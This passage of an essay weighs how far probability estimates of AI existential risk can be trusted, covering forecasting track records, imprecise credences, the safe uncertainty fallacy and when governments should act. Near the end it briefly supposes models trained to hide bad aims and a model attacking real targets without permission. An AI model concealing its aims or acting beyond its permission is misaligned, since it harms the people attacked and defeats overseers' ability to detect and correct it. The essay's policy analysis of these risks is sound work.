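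Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that track records can't identify the best forecaster of very rare events. A forecaster who knows the true probability of every event is better than one who also knows it but never forecasts below 1 per cent, because the second greatly exaggerates one-in-a-million risks. Yet showing this reliably would take around a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring rule, and about a trillion with the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome.

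The calculation concerns only the difference between 1 per cent and much smaller probabilities. A few dozen events like superintelligence would be plenty to tell a forecaster who said 10 per cent from one who said 90, but we have no such events, so we cannot score those forecasts.

A product manager at Metaculus replied that refusing to give numbers leaves people with vague words, which they interpret very differently. Even "negligible", a word Narayanan and Kapoor use, is a claim about probability. Metaculus's estimate of the probability that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34 per cent in mid-December 2021 to 70 per cent on 11 February 2022, about two weeks before the invasion, while newspapers were publishing confident articles on both sides. This shows that numerical forecasts can help with an unusual event, although forecasters had many earlier wars to learn from.

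The reply also describes two people who put the risk from AI at one in a million and 10 per cent. Both would worry more if a cyberattack using AI shut down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic gives this a 1 per cent chance and would raise her estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. The other person gives it an 80 per cent chance and would move only from 10 to 10.2 per cent.

The sceptic's numbers are inconsistent. If there is a 1 per cent chance that her estimate will rise to one in a thousand, her present estimate should be at least 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the figure she gave. Either her present estimate is too low or the attack should raise it to at most one in 10,000. This supports using numbers, because nobody could have found the mistake if she had called the risk "tiny" and the attack "alarming".

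People can also trust published estimates more than the evidence justifies. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that forecasters will copy earlier estimates, and the answers AI models give are an extreme case of this. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. The middle 90 per cent of the models' answers ranged from 3.5 to 15.8 per cent, compared with 0 to 70 per cent among 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the same question.

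Almost a fifth of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the models are probably repeating what people have written, so their agreement adds very little evidence. A reader who treated them as 241 independent experts would become much too confident in the estimate of 10 per cent.

Both sides of this dispute can keep their main point. People can check a probability when the reasoning behind it is published with it, whereas a survey number without reasoning mostly reflects how worried the respondents are. Governments also need to compare the risk with a policy to the risk without it, which the probability people usually publish doesn't allow. As one reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay observed, the probability of a disaster already includes what people will do to prevent it. If astronomers would certainly deflect an asteroid, the chance that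 it hits Earth is close to zero, but that is no reason to cancel the deflection mission.

### A range instead of a number

Some philosophers think a person with poor evidence should have an imprecise credence rather than a single one. An imprecise credence is a set of probabilities that the evidence does not rule out. Suppose she thinks the pessimistic argument has a 40 to 80 per cent chance of being sound, and that the risk is 99 per cent if it is sound and between 2 and 30 per cent if it is not. Her overall credence then runs from 41 to 85 per cent.

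Reporting a range of 41 to 85 per cent is more honest than reporting 61 per cent, and it can still be enough for a decision. Suppose a precaution costs 10 units and would certainly prevent a loss of 200. It is worth taking if the probability of the loss is above 5 per cent, and the whole range is above that. A range from 1 to 50 per cent would not settle the matter. The decision would then require a further rule, such as preparing for the highest probability in the range, and people disagree about which rule is reasonable.

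Evidence can also widen a range of probabilities. If someone whose range is 1 to 50 per cent makes an observation with a likelihood ratio of 4, her new range is 4 to 80 per cent. If she started from 0 to 100 per cent because she knew nothing, no observation of this kind would narrow it, since multiplying odds of zero by any number leaves zero. Even someone who uses a range therefore needs judgement to rule out some probabilities before she can learn from evidence.

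Some decisions can't wait until the experts agree, because doing nothing is also a choice. People who manage risks therefore often have to work with imprecise and disputed probabilities drawn from experts' judgement. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching it. Like people who warn about AI, those engineers had no large statistical trials to cite.

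One objection is that this reasoning would forbid almost anything, since someone can always imagine a disaster so large that even a minute chance of it seems to matter. The essay replies that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from minute. This is true of most of the published estimates, but the reply depends on taking those estimates seriously, which Narayanan and Kapoor refuse to do.

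### What doubt implies for action

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks nobody can foresee the long-term effects of a radical technology. In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), he points out that when the printing press was new, people had no real idea of what it would do. He recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI, treating every specific scenario as unlikely, and concludes that "we should take the plunge".

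Alexander uses the term "safe uncertainty fallacy" for the argument that because a situation is completely uncertain, everything will be fine. If astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth, nobody would know what to expect, but that would not be a reason to relax. It would be another counting argument to list a hundred things the aliens might want, from studying us to buying uranium, and conclude that they probably won't kill everyone because that is only one item on the list. We would have no reason to treat the items as equally likely.

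Another reason Cowen's point about specific scenarios fails is that many different scenarios could end in extinction by AI. If there were a hundred equally likely scenarios and thirty of them ended in extinction, each scenario would have a probability of 1 per cent, but the probability of extinction would be 30 per cent.

Alexander, too, overstates his case when he says that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it 50 per cent. The figure depends on how she divides up the possibilities, as the cube factory showed. He reached his own estimate of 33 per cent by thinking about the question for a long time.

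Cowen has a better argument, which Alexander leaves out. He thinks the relatively calm period most Americans have lived through is ending anyway, so people would face deep uncertainty even if AI were stopped. He also thinks AI might help with other dangers or prevent China from taking the lead. He is right that stopping AI carries risks too. But if nobody can predict a technology's long-term effects, Cowen cannot know that these benefits will outweigh the harm, as he expects.

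He also suspects that people who discuss AI long enough talk themselves into pessimism, because destruction is easier to describe than the many ways a society might hold together. This is a reason to trust pessimistic arguments somewhat less, but in the formula, lower trust moves a person towards her fallback, and if she really is agnostic, her fallback is not close to zero.

The same applies to Narayanan and Kapoor, who claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. Another reader asked how they could be confident of this if forecasts about AI are so unreliable. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and the reader wanted those policies to help if the risk were high as well. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom, but that is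 a principle about how governments should behave and does not make the risk any smaller.

The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by about a hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes the problem for governments as an "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, but good evidence about its risks takes time to gather. Governments that act early may adopt rules that turn out to be useless or harmful, while those that wait for strong evidence may act too late.

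Whether to wait for more evidence depends on how likely the danger is to be real and how likely it is to give timely warning. Suppose a precaution costs 10 units and prevents a loss of 200, and the danger has a 20 per cent chance of being real. A government that waits pays nothing if there is no danger, 10 if there is a danger and the evidence arrives in time, and 200 if the evidence arrives too late. Waiting is cheaper on average than acting now only if a real danger would give timely warning more than 79 per cent of the time. That threshold would be 53 per cent if the danger had a 10 per cent chance of being real, and 95 per cent if it had a 50 per cent chance.

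Barnett and colleagues disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares about how likely a timely warning is. Two people who differ on this could both put the risk at 20 per cent and still disagree about whether to act now.

The example also assumes that the precaution works and that there are only two choices. A government can instead pay for better evidence, for example by having testers search for models that other researchers have trained to hide bad aims. It can also decide beforehand what it will do if certain evidence appears. For example, a rule could stop a company from training more capable models after one of its models attacks real targets without permission. Such a rule imposes little burden if no such attack happens, and the company knows in advance what would trigger it.
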